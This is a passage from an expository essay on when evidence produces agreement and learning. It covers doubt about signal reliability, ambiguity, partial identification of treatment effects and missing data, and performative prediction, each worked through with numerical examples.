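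The last two columns show that this is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Gina and Hal give probability 0 to the same events, so their opinions about all future trial reports merge. But the reports don't settle whether the drug works, since any long-run share could occur in either state. In Liang's extreme case, an endless run of signals for A could mean that the state is A and the signals are perfectly reliable, or that the state is B and they are perfectly misleading. Merging on future signals is therefore of limited use to someone whose decision depends on the state. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, an economist judging a policy wants to know what the policy will do, not what other researchers will estimate.

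### Does a small doubt do small damage?

If everyone knows exactly how reliable the signals are, R tends to 0 or grows without limit, and everyone learns the state. Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a tiny doubt about reliability can leave more than a tiny disagreement.

Suppose Gina and Hal now know much more about trials. Gina is 99 per cent sure that the share of correct reports is within half a percentage point of 76 per cent. She spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over all shares from 0 to 100 per cent. Hal's opinion is the same except that it centres on 74 per cent. Gina starts with a credence of 1/3 that the drug works and Hal with 2/3. The table gives their approximate credences if exactly 76 per cent of the reports are positive.

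| Trials | Gina: drug works | Hal: drug works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

For the first few thousand trials, Hal can attribute the difference between 74 and 76 per cent to chance, so he treats the reports as good evidence. After 20,000 trials he no longer can, because he had been nearly certain that the share would be within half a point of 74 per cent if the drug worked and of 26 per cent if it didn't, and 76 per cent is outside both ranges. That leaves the 1 per cent of his opinion that he spread evenly, on which a share of 76 per cent is equally likely whether or not the drug works. His R is therefore 1, and his credence returns to 2/3.

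Gina foresees this. She is 99 per cent sure that she will learn whether the drug works and that Hal will end up back where he started, at 2/3. Hal expects the same with the roles reversed. Gina gives the drug a 1/3 chance of working. She would end up about 1/3 away from Hal if it works and about 2/3 away if it doesn't, so she expects a final gap of about 5/9, more than the 1/3 they started with.

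Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in any model where people know how reliable the signals are, adding a suitable doubt about the reliabilities, however small, can make two people nearly certain that their credences will end up further apart than some fixed amount. Each person is still nearly sure of learning the state if their doubt is small enough. But agreement also requires each to expect the other to learn it from the same share of signals. This theorem concerns the infinitely long run, and they also prove that the credences can stay close for as long as one likes before diverging if the doubt is small enough. But in one of their calculations, with a doubt of one in a thousand, the expected gap starts to rise quickly after only about 30 signals.

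Hal would be surer of the drug with 74 per cent positive reports than with 76, which may seem perverse. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reaction with an example in which inspectors look for radioactive residue as evidence of a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would be close to proof, but residue in every building in the country would suggest faulty instruments. They also show that the problem remains if one requires that more signals for A never lower anyone's credence in A, though each person then expects lasting disagreement in only one of the two states.

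The prospect of disagreement can affect decisions before any signals arrive. Suppose Gina has a ticket that pays 1 if the drug works, and Hal can offer to buy it. If both knew the reliabilities, they would agree about the ticket's value later, so he would buy now at her price of 1/3, for an expected gain of 1/3. With the small doubt about the reliabilities, he expects a 2/3 chance of learning that the ticket is worth 1 while Gina will still sell it for 1/3. Waiting gives him an expected gain of 4/9, so he waits for the evidence.

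### The doubts that last

The abrupt drop in Hal's opinion from near certainty to a flat 1 per cent is artificial. With smoother doubts, the outcome depends on how quickly the density falls with distance from the share a person expects.

Suppose Gina expects 90 per cent of reports to be correct and Hal expects 60 per cent. Both have a prior credence of 0.5 that the drug works, and 90 per cent of the reports are positive. Hal expects a positive share of 0.6 if the drug works and 0.4 if it doesn't, so the observed share misses these by 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. His R is therefore the density of a miss of 0.5 divided by the density of a miss of 0.3. The table gives his final credence if his doubt follows a normal distribution, whose tails fall off very fast, or a Cauchy distribution, a similar-looking bell curve whose tails fall off only as the inverse square of the distance from the centre.

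| Scale of the doubt | Normal tails | Cauchy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.722 |
| 0.05 | 1.0000 | 0.732 |
| 0.01 | 1.0000 | 0.735 |

Under both shapes, Gina's credence approaches 1 as the doubt shrinks. With normal tails, Hal's does too, because shrinking the scale makes the larger miss ever less probable relative to the smaller one. With Cauchy tails, the ratio of the two densities approaches (0.3/0.5)², or 0.36. An agent with both priors would have a credence ranging from about 0.735 to 1, however small the doubt.

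In general, for families of doubts that behave smoothly as they shrink, agreement survives only if each person's R goes to 0 at the share the other expects when the state is A, and likewise with the states swapped. Exponential tails satisfy this condition, but power-law tails do not. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that power-law tails are hard to dismiss because a normal distribution whose spread is unknown becomes a distribution with power-law tails, so anyone who is unsure how wrong she might be has them. The disagreement shrinks if the two people expect similar shares. If Hal had expected 85 per cent, he would have ended at 0.996. With smooth doubts, the lasting gap is therefore large only when people's expectations about the evidence differ a lot, as they might about a new kind of evidence.

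### Signals whose meaning keeps changing

Gina and Hal at least assume that the reliability of the trials is fixed. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, drop this assumption too. In their example, an agent draws one ball in each period from an urn of five. A single coin toss at the start fixes the colour of one ball for every period. A different administrator chooses the other four each period, and must include at least one black ball and one white. The agent wants to know the fixed ball's colour. If it is black, the chance of drawing black can be anywhere from 2/5 to 4/5 in each period. If it is white, the chance can be anywhere from 1/5 to 3/5.

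Her credal set has one prior, 0.5 for each colour, but many likelihoods, one for each way the administrators might behave. Suppose 60 per cent of the draws are black. If every administrator included only one black ball, the record is much easier to explain with a black fixed ball. If every administrator included three, the chance of black with a white fixed ball is exactly 60 per cent, so the record favours white. Conditioning every member gives these ranges for the credence that the fixed ball is black:

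| Draws | Black | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.372 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.260 | 0.953 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.005 | 1.000 |

The probability functions in the agent's credal set approach certainty in opposite answers, so the agent's credence spreads from exactly 0.5 to almost the whole range between 0 and 1. More data widen the spread, because under each function the draws further confirm the answer it already favors.

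Epstein and Schneider avoid this by letting the agent reconsider how the past signals arose. She applies the earlier cut-off for stubborn priors to whole theories, each made up of a prior and a likelihood for every past draw. With a cut-off of 0.1, she keeps the theory that every administrator included three black balls after five draws but drops it after ten. Epstein and Schneider prove that with any cut-off above 0, under mild conditions, the agent becomes certain about the fixed feature. In this example, she concludes that the fixed ball is black if more than half the draws are black. Her probability that the next draw is black still ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, because she can't learn what the next administrator will do.

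This certainty is hard to justify. The best theory assumes that whenever she drew black, the administrator had included three black balls, and whenever she drew white, only one. Nobody would have proposed that theory in advance. If the fixed ball is white and every administrator includes three black balls, 60 per cent of the draws will be black in the long run, and she will become certain that the fixed ball is black. Conditioning every member avoids this error, though it leaves her with almost no opinion.

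The division between what an agent can and can't learn is more useful in their application to investment. Their investor thinks that the average monthly return on shares has a fixed part and a part that varies by up to λ either way, in ways she doesn't understand. US share returns from 1926 to 2004 had a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points a month. With a cut-off of 0.1, her range for the average return extends either side of the observed average by λ plus about 1.07 points after ten years of data, and by λ plus about 0.38 points after all 79 years. The second term goes to 0 as the record grows, but λ remains. As in Walley's model, she can't learn from the record how large λ should be.

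### Moving in opposite directions

No toss could make Ann more confident and Bob less confident that they had a particular coin, or the reverse. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, prove a similar result for any finite number of states. Yet people do seem to change their beliefs in opposite directions on the same evidence. The paper cites an experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross in which people watched a film of a child answering some test questions correctly and others wrongly. Those who were told she came from a wealthy background raised their estimate of her reading ability, and those who were told she came from a poor one lowered theirs.

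Disagreement about what the answers meant could explain this, as it does for Gina and Hal when 60 per cent of the reports are positive. Baliga and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require such disagreement. Their agents are averse to ambiguity, so they dislike plans that do much worse in one state than in the other. Suppose a woman sees a test result and must then name a number between 0 and 1. The truth is 1 if the child reads well and 0 if not, and she loses the square of the distance between her number and the truth. The probabilities of a high, medium and low result are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 if the child reads well, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 if not. A medium result is therefore no evidence either way.

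Her credence that the child reads well is 0.9. In one version of the model, she minimises the credence-weighted average of the squares of her expected losses in the two states. Her best plan is to say about 0.92, 0.70 or 0.32 after a high, medium or low result. Before the test, the plan's expected loss is 0.33 if the child reads badly and 0.09 if she reads well. After a medium result, the losses are 0.49 and 0.09. Because this gap is larger, if her credence stayed at 0.9 she would want to hedge more and say about 0.68. Baliga and colleagues require her to carry out her original plan, so her credence must rise to about 0.93, which makes 0.70 the best answer. By symmetry, someone who started at 0.1 moves to about 0.07, so their credences move further apart after a result that both consider uninformative.

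This probably isn't learning. The new credence is whatever makes an earlier plan look right, and the result gives neither person a reason to change her mind. This way of updating also requires giving up Bayes' rule, so it doesn't affect an agent who conditions every probability function in her set. Even in this model, polarisation can't follow the highest or lowest result, because either one moves everyone in the same direction.

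Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2013), in *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence*, trace polarisation to memory instead. Their agents interpret each ambiguous signal when it arrives and remember only the interpretation. Suppose two people have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the same claim, and each reads every mixed report as favouring the side she already thinks more likely, doubling her odds on that side. After ten mixed reports, their credences are 0.999 and 0.001. Someone who remembered the original reports could notice that all ten had been mixed. Fryer and colleagues show that storing only interpretations can be the best policy for people who care mostly about the near future. *On attitude polarization under Bayesian learning with non-additive beliefs* derives polarisation from ambiguous beliefs, and shows that even people with the same prior can diverge after seeing the same arbitrarily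 large sample.

### What restores agreement

An agent can learn the truth without knowing exactly how reliable the signals are. Suppose Gina and Hal are both certain that at least three quarters of reports are positive if the drug works and at most a quarter if it doesn't. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that they will then learn the truth and agree, whatever densities they assign within those limits. Their limits can also differ. If Hal thinks a useless drug gets a much smaller share of positive reports than Gina allows, they will still agree unless he puts that share below about 1.2 per cent. But the limits must be absolute. If Gina or Hal gives some positive density to every share in both states, R is no longer 0 or infinite, and lasting disagreement is possible again.

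A second source of evidence whose reliability everyone knows also narrows the range. Suppose a laboratory's tests are positive with probability 0.75 if the drug works and 0.25 if it doesn't. If the drug works, ten tests would on average give five more positive results than negative ones, multiplying the odds by 3⁵, or 243. The range from 0.6 to 0.9 would become 0.997 to 0.9995. The difficulty is learning the laboratory's reliability in the first place. Usually someone has compared its past results with the truth, in cases where the truth became known in other ways.

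Gina and Hal could make the same kind of check on the trials. Suppose large, careful studies later settled whether 200 earlier drugs worked. About 75 per cent of the small trials had been positive for 30 of the 100 drugs that worked and for 10 of the 100 that didn't. This is evidence that R is about 1/3. With data on enough such drugs, both would approach a credence of 0.75 that the new one works. Their shared credence would be precise, though neither would know whether the drug works. They would also have to regard the new drug as similar to the earlier ones, which raises the reference class problem again. Companies tend to pay for large studies of drugs that looked promising in small ones, so the drugs whose true state is known may not be typical.

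Agents can make this check more often in some subjects than in others. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's signs of rain were misleading, and a pollster finds out at every election whether the polls were. A doctor can sometimes compare a scan with a later biopsy. Historians rarely learn the truth about a disputed event independently of the disputed sources, and inspectors may never learn whether a country that denied having a weapons programme had one. If only one country has adopted a policy, and only once, there may be no past case to check.

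## Which quantities can no amount of observation pin down?

Gina and Hal disagreed about what the trial reports meant. Some questions stay open even when every observation is accurate and everyone agrees on its meaning, because the observations don't include what the agent wants to know.

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its patients recover within a year of an operation. It loses touch with 30 per cent of them and never learns how they did. Of the other 70 per cent, 60 per cent recovered. If m is the recovery rate among the patients it lost, then

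overall recovery rate = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × m = 0.42 + 0.3m

The records contain nothing about m, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate could be anything from 0.42 to 0.72. If the hospital operated on another million patients, it would lose touch with about 300,000 of them, and the interval would still be 0.3 wide.

Economists separate this problem from sampling error. In 1949 Tjalling Koopmans proposed asking what an investigator could conclude from exact knowledge of the observations' probability distribution, which larger samples approach but never quite provide. If only one value of a quantity fits that distribution, the quantity is point-identified. If several values fit but not all, it is partially identified, and the values that fit form its identified set. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reviews the research on such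 sets that he began in 1989. With no assumptions about the missing outcomes, the width of the identified set for a rate like this one equals the share of outcomes missing. Sampling error widens the hospital's interval further. With a 95 per cent margin for chance, it runs from about 0.39 to 0.75 for 1,000 patients and from 0.419 to 0.721 for a million.

### The outcome under the other treatment

Every comparison of two treatments has the same gap, because nobody observes how a patient would have done under the treatment she didn't receive. Suppose half of a population takes a treatment, and that 60 per cent of those who take it recover, against 40 per cent of the others. Let a be the rate at which the treated would have recovered without the treatment, and b the rate at which the untreated would have recovered with it. Then

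recovery rate if everyone took it = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × b, which lies between 0.3 and 0.8

recovery rate if nobody took it = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × a, which lies between 0.2 and 0.7

The average effect of the treatment, the difference between these two rates, can be as low as 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 or as high as 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At −0.4, everyone who took the treatment would have recovered without it, and nobody who went without would have recovered with it. This would produce exactly the same records, though it sounds far-fetched.

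Before any data, the effect could have been anything from −1 to 1, so observation has halved the width of the interval, but it can't narrow it further. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, shows that if everyone receives one of two treatments and either recovers or doesn't, the interval always has a width of 1 and includes 0. Without further assumptions, no number of such records can show even whether the treatment helps or harms. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls these bounds often uninteresting in practice for this reason, and notes that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers but abandoned them as too conservative. The bounds are of little use to someone who needs to know the sign of the effect, but leaving them out of a report doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the sign.

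### What a Bayesian does with the gap

An agent with a single prior has an opinion about m before she sees any records, and she can condition on them as usual. But Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that for some quantities the prior and posterior are identical. If the agent regards the lost patients' recovery rate as unrelated to everyone else's, m is such a quantity. If she thinks the two groups are alike, learning that 60 per cent of the others recovered will change her credence about m, but only because of that opinion, which no hospital record can correct.

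Suppose Ines thinks lost patients do about as well as the rest, while Joe thinks most of them stopped answering letters because they had died. Ines's prior for m, the recovery rate among lost patients, is Beta(60,40) and Joe's is Beta(10,90), and neither lets the recorded outcomes affect it. After unlimited records, Ines is 95 per cent sure the overall recovery rate is between 0.57 and 0.63, and Joe is 95 per cent sure it is between 0.43 and 0.47. They make the same predictions about every future record. If 30 per cent of the lost patients actually recovered, the true rate is 0.51, which will stay outside both intervals however many more records they see.

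Both intervals lie well inside the identified set. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, find that this is general. In large samples, the regions where a Bayesian's posterior is densest leave out parts of the estimated identified set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges to allow for sampling error. The Bayesian still learns a good deal from the data. For a class of economic models that imply only inequalities between averages, *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that the posterior shrinks towards 0 exponentially fast outside the identified set but stays above some positive constant inside it.

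An agent with a credal set can keep every opinion about m. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, build such a set by combining one ordinary prior for whatever the data bear on with every possible prior for the rest. They prove that the set of the members' expected values converges to the identified set. In the hospital's case, members that assign probability 1 to no lost patient having recovered end at 0.42, those that assign probability 1 to every lost patient having recovered end at 0.72, and the others end in between.

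The result needs qualifying when the identified set has gaps. Suppose an agent is told only whether successive tosses of a coin match, and they match 68 per cent of the time. The coin's bias must be 0.2 or 0.8, since both give 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Each expected value for the bias is a weighted average of these two possibilities, so the set of expected values converges to the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8. That interval includes 0.5, a bias that the matches have ruled out.

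Giacomini and Kitagawa also derive the range of credence in any claim. The lowest credence is the probability that the whole identified set satisfies the claim, and the highest is the probability that at least some of it does. In the table, the agent initially treats every split of patients into recorded recoveries, recorded failures and lost patients as equally likely, and the records then arrive in the proportions above.

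| Patients | Credence that the recovery rate is above 0.4 | Credence that it is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.64 to 1.00 | 0.05 to 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

The same records make the credence that the hospital's recovery rate is above 0.4 precise, and the credence that it is above 0.5 completely imprecise. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that recorded recoveries alone will exceed half of all patients, so every member of her credal set gives at least that much credence to a rate above 0.5. These recoveries turn out not to exceed half, so whether the rate is above 0.5 then depends on the lost patients. A patient choosing between this hospital and one with a recovery rate of 0.4 will therefore become effectively sharp, but she never will if the other hospital's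 rate is 0.5.

### Is the narrower answer spuriously precise?

Ines's interval is about a fifth as wide as the identified set, and the extra precision comes entirely from her prior. Critics object most strongly when an agent chooses the prior because it looks neutral. Suppose someone who has seen unlimited records of the two treatments spreads her credence evenly over a, and independently over b. The effect of the treatment is 0.1 + 0.5 × (b − a). Because her prior makes values of b − a near 0 the most probable, she is 95 per cent sure that the effect lies between −0.29 and 0.49. She has a credence of 0.68 that the treatment does more good than harm, though she has seen no outcome that bears on a or b. An agent with the full credal set has an imprecise credence of 0 to 1 in the same claim.

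Giacomini and Kitagawa cite a warning by the economists Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton that such priors can make results "spuriously informative". The warning concerned models of how an economy responds to a shock, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. Economic data show how output, prices and interest rates move together, but several combinations of underlying shocks could produce the same movements. Researchers often assume only the direction of some responses and put a supposedly uninformative prior on the rest. When Giacomini and Kitagawa allowed every prior in a standard model of monetary policy, all the 90 per cent regions they reported contained zero. Because assumptions about direction alone left so much undetermined, the ordinary Bayesian answer came largely from the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026)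 notes that researchers have since found the same in other applications.

A single prior may still be reasonable if the agent has grounds for it. For example, nurses at a similar hospital may have tracked down all the lost patients and found that 30 per cent had recovered. Giacomini and Kitagawa accept that a justified prior yields a valid posterior, and they take no position on whether people should use one prior or many. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) recommends that all researchers report the result for the whole set, and that those with a credible prior also report the result from that prior, so that others can see how much the prior contributed.

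The full credal set takes the hypothesis that every lost patient recovered as seriously as Joe's suspicion, which hardly anyone who knows why hospitals lose touch with patients would do. If the agent's knowledge limits m to between 0.2 and 0.6, the overall rate lies between 0.48 and 0.60. Like the limit on stubborn priors in Walley's model, this restriction is a judgement that the hospital's data can't test. But it affects only the part of her opinion that the data will never inform, so unlike the choice of Walley's s, it matters as much after a million records as after ten.

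An agent can also act without narrowing her credence. Suppose a health service must give a treatment to everyone or to nobody, and knows only that its effect on the recovery rate lies between −0.4 and 0.6. At worst, treating everyone would lead to 40 fewer recoveries per hundred patients than treating nobody, while treating nobody would lead to 60 fewer than treating everyone. Manski recommends choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall, a rule called minimax regret, which here favours treatment. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) proposes a Bayesian version that averages over the quantities the data bear on and considers every prior for those the data leave open.

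### What narrows the bounds

The easiest way to narrow an identified set is to add assumptions. If the hospital assumes that its lost patients recovered at the same rate as the others, the overall rate is exactly 0.6. Researchers call this assumption "missing at random". Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal experiments, and Molinari points out that the data can't refute it. Assuming that the treatment never harms anyone narrows the range for its effect from [−0.4, 0.6] to [0, 0.6], but the agent has then assumed the sign of the effect rather than learned it from the data.

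Other assumptions let one group's records fill gaps in another's. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival under a treatment at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If all three treat the same kind of patient, the chance must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Molinari notes that the data can sometimes refute such an assumption, since intervals that don't overlap show that the patients differ. But the patients may differ even when the intervals overlap, and if one clinician sees sicker patients, the range from 0.5 to 0.6 may be wrong.

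Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." An assumption narrows a credal set by removing members without any evidence against them. An agent who is only fairly confident of the assumption should keep some credence outside the narrower range, and the data don't determine how much.

New kinds of data can replace assumptions. Suppose the hospital picks 100 of its lost patients at random, finds all of them, and learns that 30 recovered. Allowing for chance, m is probably between 0.21 and 0.39, so the overall rate is about 0.51, give or take 0.03. Tracing 100 people reduces the width from 0.3 to about 0.05, which another million ordinary records couldn't do. If 20 of the 100 had been impossible to find, their unknown outcomes would have left a width of 0.06 even before allowing for chance.

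Intervention provides the most powerful new data on a treatment's effect. In a randomised trial, something like a coin toss decides who receives the treatment, so people who would have recovered anyway end up in both groups in about the same proportions. The untreated group then shows how the treated would have done without the treatment. If 60 per cent of the treated and 40 per cent of the untreated recover, the average effect is 0.2. With 500 people in each group, the margin for chance is about 0.06 either way, whereas unlimited records of people who chose for themselves leave a range of possible average effects with a width of 1. The two kinds of study can disagree, since a trial in the population described earlier could have given any answer from −0.4 to 0.6.

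In most trials, some people don't follow their assignment. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients would take the treatment regardless of assignment, 30 per cent would refuse it regardless, and 50 per cent would follow their assignment. Comparing the two groups reveals the average effect on the 50 per cent who comply, say 0.4. But we never observe the first 20 per cent without the treatment or the 30 per cent with it. If those who always take the treatment recover at a rate of 0.6 with it, and those who always refuse recover at a rate of 0.5 without it, the average effect on all patients lies between −0.03 and 0.47.

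Economists disagree about which figure to report. Manski thinks researchers who study the effect on the obedient have changed the question to get an exact answer. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) replies that bounds alone can hide information, since two data sets may give the same bounds even when only one shows that the treatment helped anybody. It recommends reporting both the effect on the obedient and the bounds. That seems right, because the 0.4 is good evidence that the treatment works for some people, and the bounds show how little we can conclude about everyone else.

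### What no experiment reveals

Even a perfect trial measures recovery in two groups of different people, so it can't show how a particular patient would have done under the other treatment. The table describes two populations, each of a hundred patients, that would give identical results in any such trial, with 60 per cent recovering if treated and 40 per cent if not.

| Type of patient | Population A | Population B |
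|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 40 | 0 |
| Recovers only with the treatment | 20 | 60 |
| Recovers only without the treatment | 0 | 40 |
| Recovers neither way | 40 | 0 |

Of every 100 people, the treatment saves 20 and harms nobody in population A, while in population B it saves 60 and harms 40. Repeating the trial with a million people would determine the average effect almost exactly, but would show only that the treatment saves between 20% and 60% of patients. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that researchers have derived bounds of this sort for several such probabilities. The mathematics goes back to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet, who worked out what the separate probabilities of two events imply about the probability that both occur.

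Suppose a woman in the trial took the treatment and recovered, and she wants to know whether she would have recovered without it. The probability is 2/3 in population A, where 40 of the 60 patients who recover with the treatment would have recovered anyway, and 0 in population B. If the trial is her only evidence, her credence should range from 0 to 2/3. Assuming that the treatment never harms anyone would fix it at 2/3, because only population A would then fit the results. For a condition that comes back, such as a headache, she could try both options in turn, but she would have to assume that the second headache was like the first and that the earlier treatment had no lasting effect.

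Manski points out that nobody can observe how the climate would have changed over the past century if greenhouse gas emissions had been different. Scientists rely on models instead, and several dozen groups run their own. These models share the same basic physics but differ in which processes they include and how they represent them. Comparisons with past climate haven't identified a best model, and a good fit to the past doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Researchers usually average the models into a single projection, partly because they believe policymakers want one. Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio propose keeping all the credible models, since any of them might be correct, and choosing a climate policy by minimax regret.

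## Can evidence settle a question whose answer depends on the forecast?

The recovery rate among patients a hospital has lost track of has one true value, whatever anyone believes about it. Other quantities depend on what people predict. For example, climate forecasts shape policies that affect the later climate, as Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

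### Three forecasts that all come true

Suppose a regulator publishes the probability that a certain type of bank will suffer a run within the year. Depositors read the forecast, and the higher it is, the more of them withdraw their money. If the published forecast is x, the chance of a run is

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

A forecast x is self-consistent if publishing it makes it correct, that is, if f(x) = x. This equation simplifies to x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, whose solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1.

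The regulator might look for the right forecast by refitting. Each year she publishes one forecast for many similar banks, observes what share of them suffer runs, and publishes that share as the next year's forecast. The table shows the results from two starting forecasts, leaving out chance variation.

| Revision | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
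| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 7 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

A regulator who starts at 0.4 ends up forecasting no runs and seeing none, while one who starts at 0.6 ends up forecasting a run at every bank and seeing those runs happen. Both have perfect records by then. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't imply that their forecasts will converge, because it applies to people who observe the same data, and the two regulators' forecasts have produced different data.

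Refitting won't lead anyone to the third solution. Near 0.5 the slope of f is 1.5, so each revision multiplies a small error by about 1.5. A regulator who starts at 0.49 is below 0.001 after twelve revisions. Even one who starts at exactly 0.5 will soon leave it, because among 100 banks the share that suffer runs typically differs from 0.5 by a few percentage points.

The regulator could learn the whole curve f by trying enough different forecasts. She would then know the chance of a run for every forecast she might publish, but not which one to publish. Unlike the hospital, whose records were incomplete, she would be missing no evidence, but the question would still have three answers.

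### A forecast that defeats itself

Now suppose drivers avoid a bridge if the published probability of a traffic jam there is 0.5 or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. A jam then happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The chance of a jam is always 0 or 1, so only those two forecasts could be self-consistent, but a forecast of 1 prevents the jam and a forecast of 0 causes it. Refitting the forecast to each new outcome gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) has a similar example, in which the forecast of the fastest route becomes wrong because many drivers follow it.

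The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public forecasts can defeat themselves in this way, and that accurate economic forecasts are therefore generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg with Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that self-consistent forecasts can exist. For a single probability x, the difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x is 0 and at most 0 when x is 1. If f has no jumps, the difference must be exactly 0 for some x from 0 to 1, and that x is a self-consistent forecast. There can be more than one, for example three. The bridge has no self-consistent forecast because its f drops from 1 to 0 at 0.5.

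### Retraining a model on its own effects

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem after Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave it a general form in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their opening example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks he is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. When predictions change outcomes in this way, developers commonly retrain the model on new data, as the regulator did.

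Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first one produces when people use it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, which is a model's average error on the data that its own use produces. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged. If the error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the regulator's stable forecasts are the self-consistent ones.

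One of their examples, with figures added, shows how a stable forecast can differ from an optimal one. A lender has two groups of applicants. If it forecast 0.5 for everyone, 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would repay. But it gives better terms to people it expects to repay, so raising a group's forecast by ten percentage points raises its repayment rate by two points. The stable forecast for the first group is 0.75, because 75 per cent then repay. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, although only 77 per cent then repay. This forecast overstates the repayment rate, but it makes repayment more predictable, so the average squared error is 0.183 instead of 0.188. For the second group, the stable forecast is 0.25 and the optimal forecast is about 0.17.

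The lender that publishes the optimal forecast tells the first group that 83 per cent of them will repay, but it expects 77 per cent to. So a published forecast can differ from the forecaster's credence even when her only aim is to reduce her error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if three conditions hold. A small change in the model must have only a limited effect on the data, with the sensitivity measured by ε. The loss, which measures error, must change smoothly, to a degree measured by β. The loss must also curve upwards strongly enough around its lowest point, as measured by γ. If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is dropped.

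For a single probability scored by squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the condition is that this slope is below 1. In the lender's case it is 0.2, so retraining from 0.7 gives 0.74, then 0.748, and so on towards 0.75. The regulator's curve reaches a slope of 1.5, and the slope of the bridge's curve has no upper limit. When forecasts affect outcomes only weakly, evidence settles the question because it could confirm only one answer.

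That answer can still be a bad forecast. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.8x. Because the slope is below 1, refitting always leads to 0.5, the only self-consistent forecast. Half the banks then suffer runs, and the average squared error is 0.25, the largest any forecast can have here. If the regulator always published 0, only 10 per cent of banks would suffer runs, and the error would be 0.1. Publishing 1 would give the same error, but 90 per cent of banks would suffer runs. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, in which the methods that look for a stable model converge to the one with the greatest performative risk.

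Researchers have since proposed several changes to retraining. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one that adds a penalty to prevent large jumps between versions. This could help somewhat on the bridge. If the forecaster starts at 0.4 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, her next forecasts are 0.46, 0.514, 0.463 and 0.516. They stay near 0.5 instead of swinging between 0 and 1, but they never settle, because no forecast is stable.

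### Calibrated but uninformative

Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that are accurate, in one sense, however the forecasts affect the outcomes. This holds even if the forecasts make the chance of the event jump, as on the bridge. An algorithm corrects its forecasts round by round and stores every version. For each new case, the forecaster picks a stored version at random. The remaining inaccuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds.

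A forecaster on the bridge could use this idea by publishing 0.49 on half the days and 0.51 on the other half, chosen at random. The bridge jams on the days when she publishes 0.49, so the average forecast and the share of days with jams are both 0.5. To test for subtler errors, one multiplies each day's gap between outcome and forecast by some function c of the forecast, and checks that the average is close to 0. Here the average is

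0.255 × (c(0.49) − c(0.51))

This is close to 0 for any c that varies smoothly, and she can bring it closer by choosing two forecasts nearer each other. But anyone who sorts the days by forecast will see that the bridge jammed every time she said 0.49 and never when she said 0.51. One algorithm that Perdomo uses covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, so it wouldn't cover this one.

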